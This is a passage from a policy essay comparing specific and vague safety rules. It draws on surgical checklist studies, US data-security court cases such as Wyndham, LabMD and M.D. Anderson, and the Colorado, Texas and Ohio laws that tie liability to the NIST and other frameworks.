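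*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a checklist for surgical teams in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

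Those figures are remarkable for a one-page checklist, but the study's design leaves some doubt about how much the checklist contributed. No hospitals went without it during the same period, so other improvements could have contributed. The staff also knew that researchers were watching. Besides the checklist, each hospital received the researchers' feedback on weaknesses they had seen there, and lectures, written material or direct guidance from the local leader who introduced the checklist.

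From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect under ordinary conditions by comparing three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

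This null result doesn't prove that the checklist was useless. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A fall of about 10% would be well worth having, and the study could easily have missed it. But the figures do rule out, for Ontario, anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital trial.

Most of the proposed explanations concern how hospitals used the checklist. Urbach and colleagues thought that more intensive team training or better monitoring might have produced a larger effect. In an accompanying editorial, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not carried out the checklist properly, despite what their hospitals reported. Three months may also have been too short for teams to change their habits. Another possibility is that the original trial overstated the benefit, because it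 had no comparison group and its hospitals started with more room to improve.

Leape's explanation has some direct support. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) sent observers to 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time, but the observers did not see a single team complete all 13 items, and the average was four. Paper compliance therefore occurred even with instructions about as concrete as instructions get. Ticking "antibiotics given" is still quicker than asking the anaesthetist whether they were.

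### Whether anybody looks at the work

AI companies have begun to write checklists too. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes work with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. Many participants said that individual enthusiasts did fairness work on their own initiative, which sometimes hurt their careers. They hoped a checklist would make this work a normal part of the job and give employees grounds to raise concerns before launch.

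The practitioners also expected a bad checklist to fail as surgical checklists sometimes have. They worried that teams would reduce a difficult judgement to yes-or-no boxes, and that a checklist that didn't fit the existing schedule would become one more form to complete at the end. They wanted items that matched the stages of their work and support from managers who otherwise rewarded speed. The study recorded what practitioners wanted but did not measure whether the finished checklist made a product fairer.

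The evidence from both fields supports a fairly modest claim, that specific instructions supply knowledge the reader lacks and rule out sincere misunderstandings such as the one about Base64. But an instruction has to be correct and current, and it has to reach people while they are doing the relevant work. Even then, it doesn't help much with someone who would rather tick the box than follow it.

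That requires somebody to inspect the product, and the freelancer study contains a small example. When a freelancer submitted a program that stored passwords in plain text, Naiakshina and colleagues, still posing as the client, replied that they had seen the passwords in clear text and asked for secure storage. All 18 freelancers who received this message changed their programs, usually within a few hours, and 12 switched to hashing. Checking the database once and then asking for secure storage worked about as well as including the request in the original task.

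Only four of the 18 reached best practice. Another six used Base64 or encryption, and the researchers accepted their programs because they were imitating a client who knew nothing about security and would approve anything that looked scrambled. A client given one more sentence of guidance, naming the function and setting to look for, could have rejected those programs.

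## Data-security cases where companies argued the rule was too vague

The client in the freelancer study could ask for secure storage and send back a bad program without defining "secure". But when a US government agency demands reasonable security, a company can argue in court that the requirement is too vague to enforce. Three federal appeals court rulings between 2015 and 2021 help to show whether vague wording protects careless organisations. A hotel company lost, while a medical laboratory and a cancer hospital won.

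### Wyndham and the word "unfair"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress deliberately left the meaning of "unfair" open because it thought businesses would invent new abuses faster than it could list them. In 1994 it added that a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In 2005 the FTC began using this law against companies with poor cybersecurity.

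Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took the payment card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points in its network. At one hotel, the user name and password for a system made by Micros Systems were both "micros". The FTC also alleged that Wyndham failed to look for the malware from the first attack, which the hackers used again in the second.

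In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice because the FTC had never told companies which security practices they needed. It wanted the agency's requirements stated with "ascertainable certainty", a phrase from earlier cases. The Third Circuit rejected this argument, mainly because courts require different amounts of notice in different settings.

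Courts demand ascertainable certainty when they defer to an agency's own reading of a law or regulation. An agency may choose any reasonable reading, including a strict one, and may change it after an election, so companies have trouble predicting it. Courts are easier to predict because they look for the best reading by familiar methods. When a court itself interprets a civil law on business activity, the law fails only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". (In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which probably makes this lenient test more common.)

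Wyndham argued seven times during the case that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The judges accepted this, so they applied the lenient test and concluded that Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant.

The judges found the statute easily clear enough because, under its three-part test, companies had to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security. They acknowledged that some cases would be close, but held that a company has no right to a law that removes all doubt. Wyndham's case did not look close, since the FTC had accused it of having no firewalls or encryption at all in certain places, rather than weak ones. The judges also thought that after the second attack, Wyndham should have realised that a court might find its security inadequate.

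The FTC's published guidance strengthened the case against Wyndham. In 2007, a year before the first attack, the agency issued a guidebook for businesses with a checklist for a sound security plan. It recommended firewalls, strong passwords and prompt software updates, advised companies to consider encrypting sensitive files, and warned that hackers try default passwords early. Although the guidebook didn't state that the law required any of these measures, the Third Circuit thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its practices might be illegal.

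The judges also relied on complaints that the FTC had filed against other companies. They compared the allegations against Wyndham with those in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions and found close matches on five points, including poor passwords and failure to detect intruders. They conceded it might be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have read such complaints, but Wyndham hadn't claimed to be unaware of them. They gave little weight to the settlements that followed, because a settlement sets out what one company must do in future, and the company doesn't admit breaking the law.

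The ruling came before trial, so the court had to assume the FTC's allegations were true, and it never decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair. Wyndham also barely argued that its practices could pass the cost-benefit test. A company with mediocre security that argued its case more fully might have had more success.

### LabMD and the "reasonably designed" programme

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had marked the whole "My Documents" folder for sharing, and from July 2007 to May 2008 the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, social security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. Between two and five million people were on the file-sharing network at any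 time.

A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive a copy. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013. Its administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency's lawyers had not proved that consumers suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and issued an order against LabMD.

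The FTC ordered LabMD to run a "comprehensive information security program that is reasonably designed to protect" personal information. The programme had to include a responsible employee, a risk assessment, reasonable safeguards against the risks it identified, care in choosing suppliers, and adjustments after testing. An outside professional had to assess the programme every two years for twenty years. Much of this resembles NIST's AI framework.

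In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and that its negligence was an unfair practice. The court still vacated the FTC's order because it did not require LabMD to stop any specific act.

The appeals judges objected to the order because of what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $41,484 a day, or about $15 million a year. If the FTC accused LabMD of leaving a safeguard, "x", out of its programme, LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert would disagree. Nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them, so the FTC could not prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard for holding a company in contempt. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC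 could come back to ask for y and then z, until the court was helping to manage the company.

One weakness in the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning is that judges and juries regularly choose between experts on reasonable care in ordinary negligence suits. However, the plaintiff in those suits has a lighter burden of proof and usually seeks compensation for past harm, whereas the FTC sought an order backed by daily penalties. The court also called the programme's five elements equally vague, although anyone could check whether LabMD had put an employee in charge. It did not consider whether the outside assessor might have helped to settle a dispute over x.

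The FTC could have written a more specific order. The judges suggested that if the complaint had been only about LimeWire, an enforceable order might have required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That would have left other security gaps open, but the complaint described several of those precisely too. For instance, the FTC accused LabMD of running operating systems that their makers no longer supported and of not using penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. The agency could have turned those accusations into instructions, but it used the kind of general language it had been putting in its orders since the early 2000s.

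LabMD had also argued before the commissioners that the law itself was too vague. They rejected the argument, and the appeals court didn't rule on it. A careless company can therefore use the court's decision to challenge a vaguely worded order, but not the finding that it was careless.

### M.D. Anderson and "a mechanism"

In 2012 a thief stole a laptop from a faculty member at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The laptop was not encrypted or password-protected, and it held health information on 29,021 people. Later that year a trainee lost an unencrypted USB drive with data on more than 2,000 people, and in 2013 a visiting researcher lost another with data on nearly 3,600.

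The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the security and privacy rules under HIPAA, the main US law on health data. One of these rules required hospitals to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt electronic protected health information". The requirement was "addressable", meaning that a hospital could use another reasonable method if it explained why encryption did not suit its circumstances. M.D. Anderson had chosen encryption. HHS fined it $1,348,000 for breaking the encryption rule and $3 million for disclosing patients' data.

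In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), the Fifth Circuit vacated a fine against the hospital. M.D. Anderson's main argument was that the penalty law did not cover state institutions, but the court left that question aside and ruled on other grounds. It held that the hospital plainly had an encryption mechanism. The hospital required staff to sign an agreement to encrypt confidential data on portable devices, gave them a tool called IronKey, and trained them to use it. It also had ways to encrypt emails and files. Three people had failed to use the mechanism, or the hospital had enforced it too loosely, but the rule did not specify how well a mechanism had to work or how consistently staff had to use it.

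The judges imagined an organisation that pays for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives, three of which leave the factory unencrypted by accident. Under the government's theory, the organisation would be in breach if a thief stole those three. The judges said HHS would have to write a stricter rule if it wanted one.

The fine had three other defects:

- HHS defined disclosure as releasing, transferring, providing access to or divulging information "outside the entity holding the information". The court held that this required the hospital to do something and an outsider to receive the data. Being robbed did not count, and HHS conceded that it could not show that anyone outside had received anything.
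- HHS had imposed no penalty on Cedars-Sinai, another medical centre, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. It could not explain the difference.
- Congress had capped penalties for this level of fault at $100,000 a year for each requirement. HHS had used a cap of $1.5 million. At the correct figure, the encryption penalty for 2011 to 2013 could not have exceeded $300,000. HHS had admitted during the appeal that it could defend no more than $450,000 in total.

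Most of the $4.3 million fine was for disclosure, and HHS lost on that part because its definition of disclosure was fairly exact. A stricter encryption rule would therefore not have saved the fine.

### A vague law, a vague order and an undemanding rule

The two courts addressed different problems, which would need different fixes. Neither victory establishes that companies can escape a law because it is vague. The chatbot wordings here are invented.

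| Weakness | Case | The same weakness in a rule for chatbots | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague law | Wyndham | "No company may release an unfair or dangerous chatbot." | Guidance and past cases that name bad practices |
| A vague order made under a law | LabMD | "The company shall run a reasonably designed safety programme." | An order that names what the company must do or stop doing |
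| An undemanding rule | M.D. Anderson | "The company shall have a mechanism to detect users in crisis." | A requirement that the mechanism covers every conversation and passes a test |

The third weakness is different from vagueness, though people can easily confuse the two. A judge can tell whether a hospital has a mechanism for encryption, and the hospital won because it clearly had one. HHS might even have done better with vaguer wording. If it had required "a reasonably effective mechanism", it could have argued that an agreement and a training course were not enough when staff carried unencrypted data out of the building.

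### How the agencies rewrote their demands

The LabMD ruling binds courts in only three states, but the FTC changed its orders nationally. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, the head of its consumer protection bureau, described the changes on the FTC's website and cited the ruling as one reason for them. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) also discussed the ruling's influence in its review of the seven data-security orders of 2019, including one against the credit bureau Equifax.

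The new orders still require a general security programme, but they add safeguards that address what went wrong at each company, such as encryption, access controls, yearly staff training or a system for installing software updates. Outside assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions, including samples, interviews and documents, and the FTC can refuse to reapprove an assessor who does poor work. A senior officer must certify each year that the company has complied. The assessment and certification requirements may matter as much as the safeguards.

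Lawyers disagreed about whether this was enough. Doug Meal, who had represented Wyndham, and three colleagues titled their article *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020). UNC School of Law's *New and improved* asked whether the orders would survive another challenge. Courts have few chances to decide this because companies agree to such orders in settlements.

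Smith offered only indirect evidence of the orders' effect. The FTC post cites a 2013 study by Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, which found reported breaches about 35% less likely at companies with an information technology executive in top management. The finding supports involving senior people, though companies that promote such executives may also take security more seriously in other ways. The study did not compare specific orders with general ones, and Smith gave no figures on breaches at the seven companies.

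HHS took longer to respond. In January 2025 it proposed new security rules in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, which rejects the idea that a signed agreement to encrypt devices is enough. The rules would make clear that encryption must be in place throughout an organisation.

HHS also audited compliance with the flexible rules in 2016 and 2017, at 166 "covered entities", such as hospitals and insurers, and 41 of their contractors. Only 14% of the covered entities were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks, and 94% had failed to manage risks to a reasonable level. HHS thought some organisations treated addressable requirements as optional, and concluded that they would benefit from more specific rules.

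These are some of the best figures available on what happens under a general duty to manage risk, and the results are poor. HHS had no comparison group, so the figures don't show that specific rules would have worked better. HHS also blamed tight budgets, outdated software and managers who knew little about cybersecurity, and a clearer rule would fix none of these.

One consultant told GRIP that small and rural providers lack the staff and money to introduce the proposed encryption, multi-factor login and annual penetration tests within 240 days. In December 2025 health-care groups asked HHS to withdraw the proposal's "crushing and unprecedented provisions", HIPAA Journal reported. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025). But in 2026 an official said it was still reviewing about 4,700 comments and had made no decisions, TechTarget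 reported. HHS has since delayed the final rule until at least July 2027, more than six years after the M.D. Anderson decision.

Some companies want the proposal to be more specific. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, a trade group for electronic health records, objects that HHS would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. It argues that this would leave organisations guessing and lead to uneven enforcement. The association wants HHS to name the guidelines of one of its own cybersecurity programmes, but concedes that the programme has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main documents in 2023.

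HHS has a legal reason to avoid detailed technical standards, because it may change each of its standards only once every 12 months. If the rule required a particular method and researchers broke that method a month later, hospitals could have to keep using it for most of a year.

### Applying the cases to AI

A company that sells a dangerous chatbot could not rely on a fair-notice defence under a general consumer law. As in Wyndham's case, much would depend on whether the company had skipped precautions that official guidance already described. Voluntary guidance can therefore help a regulator, but it probably has to name specific practices. NIST's profile for generative AI recommends testing for prompt injection, so a company that never did so would find it harder to argue that it lacked fair notice. The framework's Manage 1.3 entry, on responses to high-priority risks, would help a regulator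 less because it names no specific precaution.

The comparison with Wyndham is weakest for the most advanced models. Firewalls and passwords were ordinary precautions by 2008, but experts still disagree about how to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A developer that chose the wrong test could more plausibly argue that it had no way to know it was wrong. The Third Circuit also applied a lenient vagueness standard partly because the case involved no constitutional rights. A rule about what a chatbot may say could raise free-speech questions and have to meet a stricter standard. Challengers have already argued that one state AI law is too vague.

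Vagueness can also give the regulator an advantage. The FTC has announced more than 80 data-security actions, and its *Start with security* describes them as settlements with no findings by a court. A company accused of unfair practices cannot easily predict whether it would win, and finding out is slow. LabMD won about five years after the FTC's complaint, but by then it had stopped operating. Many companies will settle, including some that a court would have cleared. The same uncertainty may lead a cautious company to drop a useful feature, such as a chatbot that talks to people about depression, while a reckless competitor releases one.

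But companies can also dispute a precise rule, as HHS found with its definition of disclosure. Suppose the law requires a developer to ask its chatbot 500 questions about self-harm "before each release". A developer that replaces the model inside a chatbot already on the market could argue that this is an update, not a release, so it didn't have to repeat the test. If the law also contained a general duty of reasonable care, the regulator could still bring a case over the untested model. After LabMD, the regulator would be wise to seek an order that names the 500 questions and the pass mark, and covers updates.

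## Colorado and Texas: laws that rely on the NIST framework

In 2024 Colorado imposed a general duty of reasonable care on companies whose AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It also gave a legal advantage to companies that followed NIST's framework. The legislature replaced the law two years later, and the state never enforced the duty. Texas has a narrower law with a similar advantage.

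### What following the framework was worth in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, disability, sex or another protected characteristic. It applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers of these systems and the "deployers" who used them had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination.

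A letting agency that used a model to score rental applicants would have been a deployer. It would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, with the assessment repeated every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the model. It would also have had to check the model for discrimination once a year and report any discrimination it found to the state attorney general. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessment.

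NIST's framework could help the agency in two ways. The first was through a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts until the other side disproves it. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that the agency had used reasonable care, provided it had met all the deployer duties and any rules the attorney general had added. One of those duties was to run a risk programme that was reasonable given the agency's size, systems and data, and given NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organisation) or another recognised framework. The framework was therefore one consideration in judging one of several duties. It did not help the model's developer in this way, because developers had to disclose information but not run a risk programme.

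The other was an affirmative defence, which had stricter conditions. The agency had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The law was drafted inconsistently. A court could judge the risk programme against either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the defence required compliance with both, or with another framework at least as strict as the Colorado law. A company that had followed only NIST's framework might have had trouble qualifying for the defence.

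Neither advantage applied outside the attorney general's own cases, so a rejected tenant could still have sued the agency under ordinary discrimination law.

A firm that wrote excellent policies but left a discriminatory model running could not have used the affirmative defence, because it had not cured the violation. The presumption would have been easier to exploit because much of what it required was documentation, though the attorney general could have rebutted it with evidence that managers had seen a disparity and ignored it. Both provisions would have required someone to decide what complying with NIST's framework means, because NIST lets each organisation choose its subcategories and set its own risk tolerance. The attorney general could have settled this by rule, but the legislature replaced the law first.

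### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 "with reservations". Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said publicly that they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser, the only official who could enforce the law, called it "really problematic". Legislators considered replacing most of it with lighter transparency rules that month, but they only postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. This history comes from xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which is not neutral but quotes the officials' own statements.

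xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, filed that complaint against Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

Enforcement stopped three days later because the parties, including Weiser, had asked for a stay. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from investigating or taking any other enforcement step over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has not yet had to request that injunction, because its deadline is 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The docket showed no request by mid-November 2026.

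The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Legislators introduced one, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but unless the court rules on an injunction before then, companies will at first be able to break it without risking action by the attorney general. Colorado agreed to this protection before any judge had considered whether xAI's arguments were right.

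### xAI's vagueness claim

Only one of xAI's six constitutional claims is about vagueness. The others concern what the 2024 law required. xAI argued that the law violated free speech by forcing it to change Grok's answers to suit Colorado's views, that it regulated business outside Colorado and burdened trade between states too heavily, and that it denied equal protection because it exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department's right to join the case rested on the equal-protection claim. More specific wording would not have answered these objections, and it might have strengthened the free-speech claim by stating more exactly which outputs the state wanted.

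xAI's vagueness claim is based on the principle of fair notice. xAI argued that an ordinary person could not tell what the law required, and that the attorney general could therefore enforce it arbitrarily. Colorado has filed no reply on the merits, so the replies in this table are ones the state's lawyers could make.

| Term in the 2024 law | xAI's objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Algorithmic discrimination" | Who has to "perceive" a protected trait? How do "differential treatment" and "impact" differ? | The law covers only *unlawful* treatment or impact, and courts have decades of discrimination cases to draw on |
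| "Diversity" and "historical discrimination" | Which groups count, and how far back? | These words appear only in an exemption, so they impose no duty, though a company relying on the exemption would have to guess |
| "Substantial factor" | It includes "any use" of AI to generate "any content" that serves as a basis for a decision | That makes the law broad, and a broad law can still be clear |
| "Reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" | The law does not define them | Negligence law has long used both, and the law listed steps that earned a presumption of care |
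| "High-level" summaries, "general" statements and "inappropriate" uses | How much detail must a developer disclose? | The attorney general could specify this by rule |
| "Reasonably likely" and "credible report" | How many consumer complaints oblige a developer to notify the state? | The duty depends on the developer's own testing or on a report from a deployer, so consumer complaints alone don't trigger it |

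Some of these objections are weak. To show that it had the right to sue, xAI stated that Grok is a high-risk system and that xAI is a developer under the law. It evidently had no trouble applying the definitions to itself, although another company might find this harder. The objection about diversity and historical discrimination is stronger, because the law does not specify which programmes qualify for the exemption.

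The best reply on reasonable care is that a developer had a fairly clear way to comply, by making the listed disclosures and following the attorney general's rules to receive the presumption of reasonable care. But xAI argued elsewhere in the complaint that a developer trying to remove one disparity may overcorrect and discriminate against somebody else, and that argument would also help its vagueness claim. Unlike a driver, who can slow down without breaking another law when unsure what counts as reasonable care, a developer has no equally safe choice. The law also did not specify how large a disparity had to be before a careful company would act on it.

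The outcome would also depend on whether the court used the lenient vagueness test from Wyndham's case or the stricter one for laws that restrict speech. xAI asked for the stricter test, which is easier to justify for a chatbot's answers on politics than for a score that ranks rental applicants. The vagueness claim therefore depends partly on whether the free-speech claim succeeds.

xAI objected too that the attorney general would both write the rules and enforce them. That does concentrate power in one official. It is also the usual way to make a general law more specific, and xAI sued before the process had finished.

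xAI sued before the law took effect, so the state could not have accused the company of breaking it. The suit is evidence that a vague duty gives a well-funded company something to challenge in court, and that a state already unhappy with its own law may not defend it for long. It is not evidence that a negligent company can use vagueness to escape liability.

### Two statutes, duty by duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" decisions in most of the areas the old law covered, but not legal services. It keeps several of the old law's duties towards individuals and drops most of those meant to prevent discrimination.

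| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None, but other discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | None |
| Search for discrimination | Yearly review by the deployer | None |
| Report to the state | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
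| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data and limitations, plus how the developer tested for discrimination and reduced it | Uses, data and known limitations, plus instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to the person | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Principal reasons, and how far the AI contributed | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the AI's role, and a way to request more |
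| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Benefit from following NIST's framework | Presumption and affirmative defence, each with conditions | None |

Some of the new duties are easier to check. An inspector can see whether the letting agency sent an explanation within 30 days. The legislature also defined meaningful human review, which the 2024 law left undefined. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and have access to the relevant evidence and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also not simply default to that output. An agency that gave the job to a receptionist who could not change the decision would clearly fail to meet this definition.

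Other parts remain general. "Commercially reasonable" is no more exact than "reasonable care", and the agency could argue that human review costs too much. The duty to explain has arguably become weaker. The 2024 law entitled a rejected applicant to the principal reasons for the decision, whereas the new one entitles the applicant to a description of the decision and the technology's part in it. "The model's score contributed to our decision to refuse your application" might satisfy the new wording without telling the applicant what to challenge. The attorney general can require more by rule.

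The two laws also differ in whom they can help. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 applications a year and its model wrongly rejects 300 people, most of them from one ethnic group. If 5% of those people ask for human review and reviewers correct two-thirds of the mistakes they see, only ten of the 300 get a fair decision. A competent yearly review under the 2024 law could have exposed the pattern and led the agency to fix the model for everyone who applied afterwards. A careless review would have produced paperwork without finding the problem. These figures are invented, but any system of individual appeals misses people who don't know they have grounds to appeal.

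Rejected applicants can still sue for discrimination. The new law confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable, and it voids contracts that shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other. Complying with the new law is no defence under any other law. But a tenant has to suspect discrimination before suing, and the agency no longer has to check for it.

Supporters emphasise the benefit to individuals. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Rodriguez argued that people refused housing or a job deserve to know the criteria and to have "an opportunity to correct mistakes". This is a sensible aim, and Rodriguez had also sponsored the earlier law. If companies send the notices, they may also do more good than a duty of care that the state keeps postponing.

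Consumer-side critics have focused on the rules that will fill in the details. In October 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen them. Graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues in a comment, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, that a right to human review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what went wrong. Thornhill wants companies to give reasons specific to the decision and to record what the reviewer considered.

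Business groups have also asked for more detail, but about enforcement. Like the other side, they want precision where it would limit someone else's discretion. Weiser's department published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the department had not defined that phrase or given examples, and that the promise would not bind it later. The Chamber also argued that some of the draft rules went beyond the statute.

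Critics of general guidance often ask for concrete examples, and the legislature authorised the attorney general to publish "illustrative examples" for different sectors, along with presumptions and objective indicators of when technology materially influences a decision. It provided much less for inspection. The act's first-year implementation budget is $46,190, on the assumption that the attorney general's department will need the equivalent of two-fifths of one extra employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that seems fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

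### A careless firm in Texas

House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. An unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. Only the attorney general can enforce these provisions, and a company has 60 days after receiving notice to cure a violation. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one.

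Under the Texas act, a company escapes liability if it discovers the violation itself through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review route also requires the company to substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework, though lawyers often summarise the provision as a defence for companies that substantially comply with the NIST framework. Colorado's 2024 defence required the company to discover and cure the violation, whereas the Texas defence mentions only discovery.

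A merely careless firm will seldom need this defence, because the requirement of intent already protects it. If a company never tests its chatbot and the chatbot gives a user in crisis a method of self-harm, the company has been negligent but has not aimed to encourage self-harm. If the letting agency's model is biased because nobody checked it, the agency did not intend the bias.

The defence could matter where one person acts deliberately and everyone else is careless. Suppose a regional manager at the agency tells a contractor to lower the scores of applicants from a religious minority. Senior managers never look at the model, so they don't notice. A year later the attorney general sues, and the court treats the manager's intent as the agency's. To use the internal-review defence, the agency would need roughly this evidence:

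- a dated record showing that an internal review found the altered scores
- testimony from the people who carried out the review
- policies, a risk register and test results that match most of a recognised framework

The agency could produce much of the third item in an afternoon with a language model, but the first two are harder to fake. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, data, performance and known limitations, and could check the review's supposed date against emails, file histories and the contractor's records. If the agency wrote its review after receiving the state's letter, the defence would probably fail.

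The state would find it harder to defeat a thin but genuine file. If a junior employee really had found the altered scores during a routine review, reported them, and heard nothing more, the agency's expert would testify that it had followed 60 of the framework's 72 subcategories and so had substantially complied. The state's expert would answer that the missing twelve include the one on evaluating bias, which matters most for a model that scores tenants. The agency would reply that NIST lets organisations choose which subcategories to follow. The judge would then face the kind of dispute that worried the Eleventh Circuit in LabMD's case, and would find little in NIST's text to resolve it.

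A more specific condition would make this easier. Texas could have required the company to have tested the model for unequal results within the past year, kept the data, and stopped using the model after a bad result. The careless agency could not meet that condition with paperwork alone.

### Ohio's earlier defence for cybersecurity

Ohio adopted the same idea for data security in its Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018. A company sued for negligence after hackers steal personal information has an affirmative defence if it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. These frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, its catalogue of security controls, the ISO 27000 standards and the CIS Controls, a list of safeguards from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The right scale for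 the programme depends on the company's size and resources and on how sensitive its data is.

The Ohio defence is broader than the Texas and Colorado ones in one important respect, because it applies to suits by the people whose data the company lost. Its conditions are also somewhat harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. The encryption rule in the M.D. Anderson case required the hospital only to have a mechanism, but a company in Ohio must comply with its own programme. If that programme requires encryption on every laptop and a thief steals an unencrypted one, the victims can argue that the defence no longer applies. Several of the listed documents also name specific safeguards, which experts can check. But a company may choose NIST's more general cybersecurity framework, and it decides what to promise in its own programme.

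Evidence that the law made data safer is hard to find. No published study seems to have compared breaches at Ohio companies with those elsewhere before and after 2018, and the defence has decided few if any reported cases. Utah and other states have passed similar laws, but that shows only that legislators like the approach. Even a good comparison might find little effect, because many companies already follow such frameworks to satisfy insurers and customers. The law also gives a weaker incentive to companies with customers across the country, since its defence covers only claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts.

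## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

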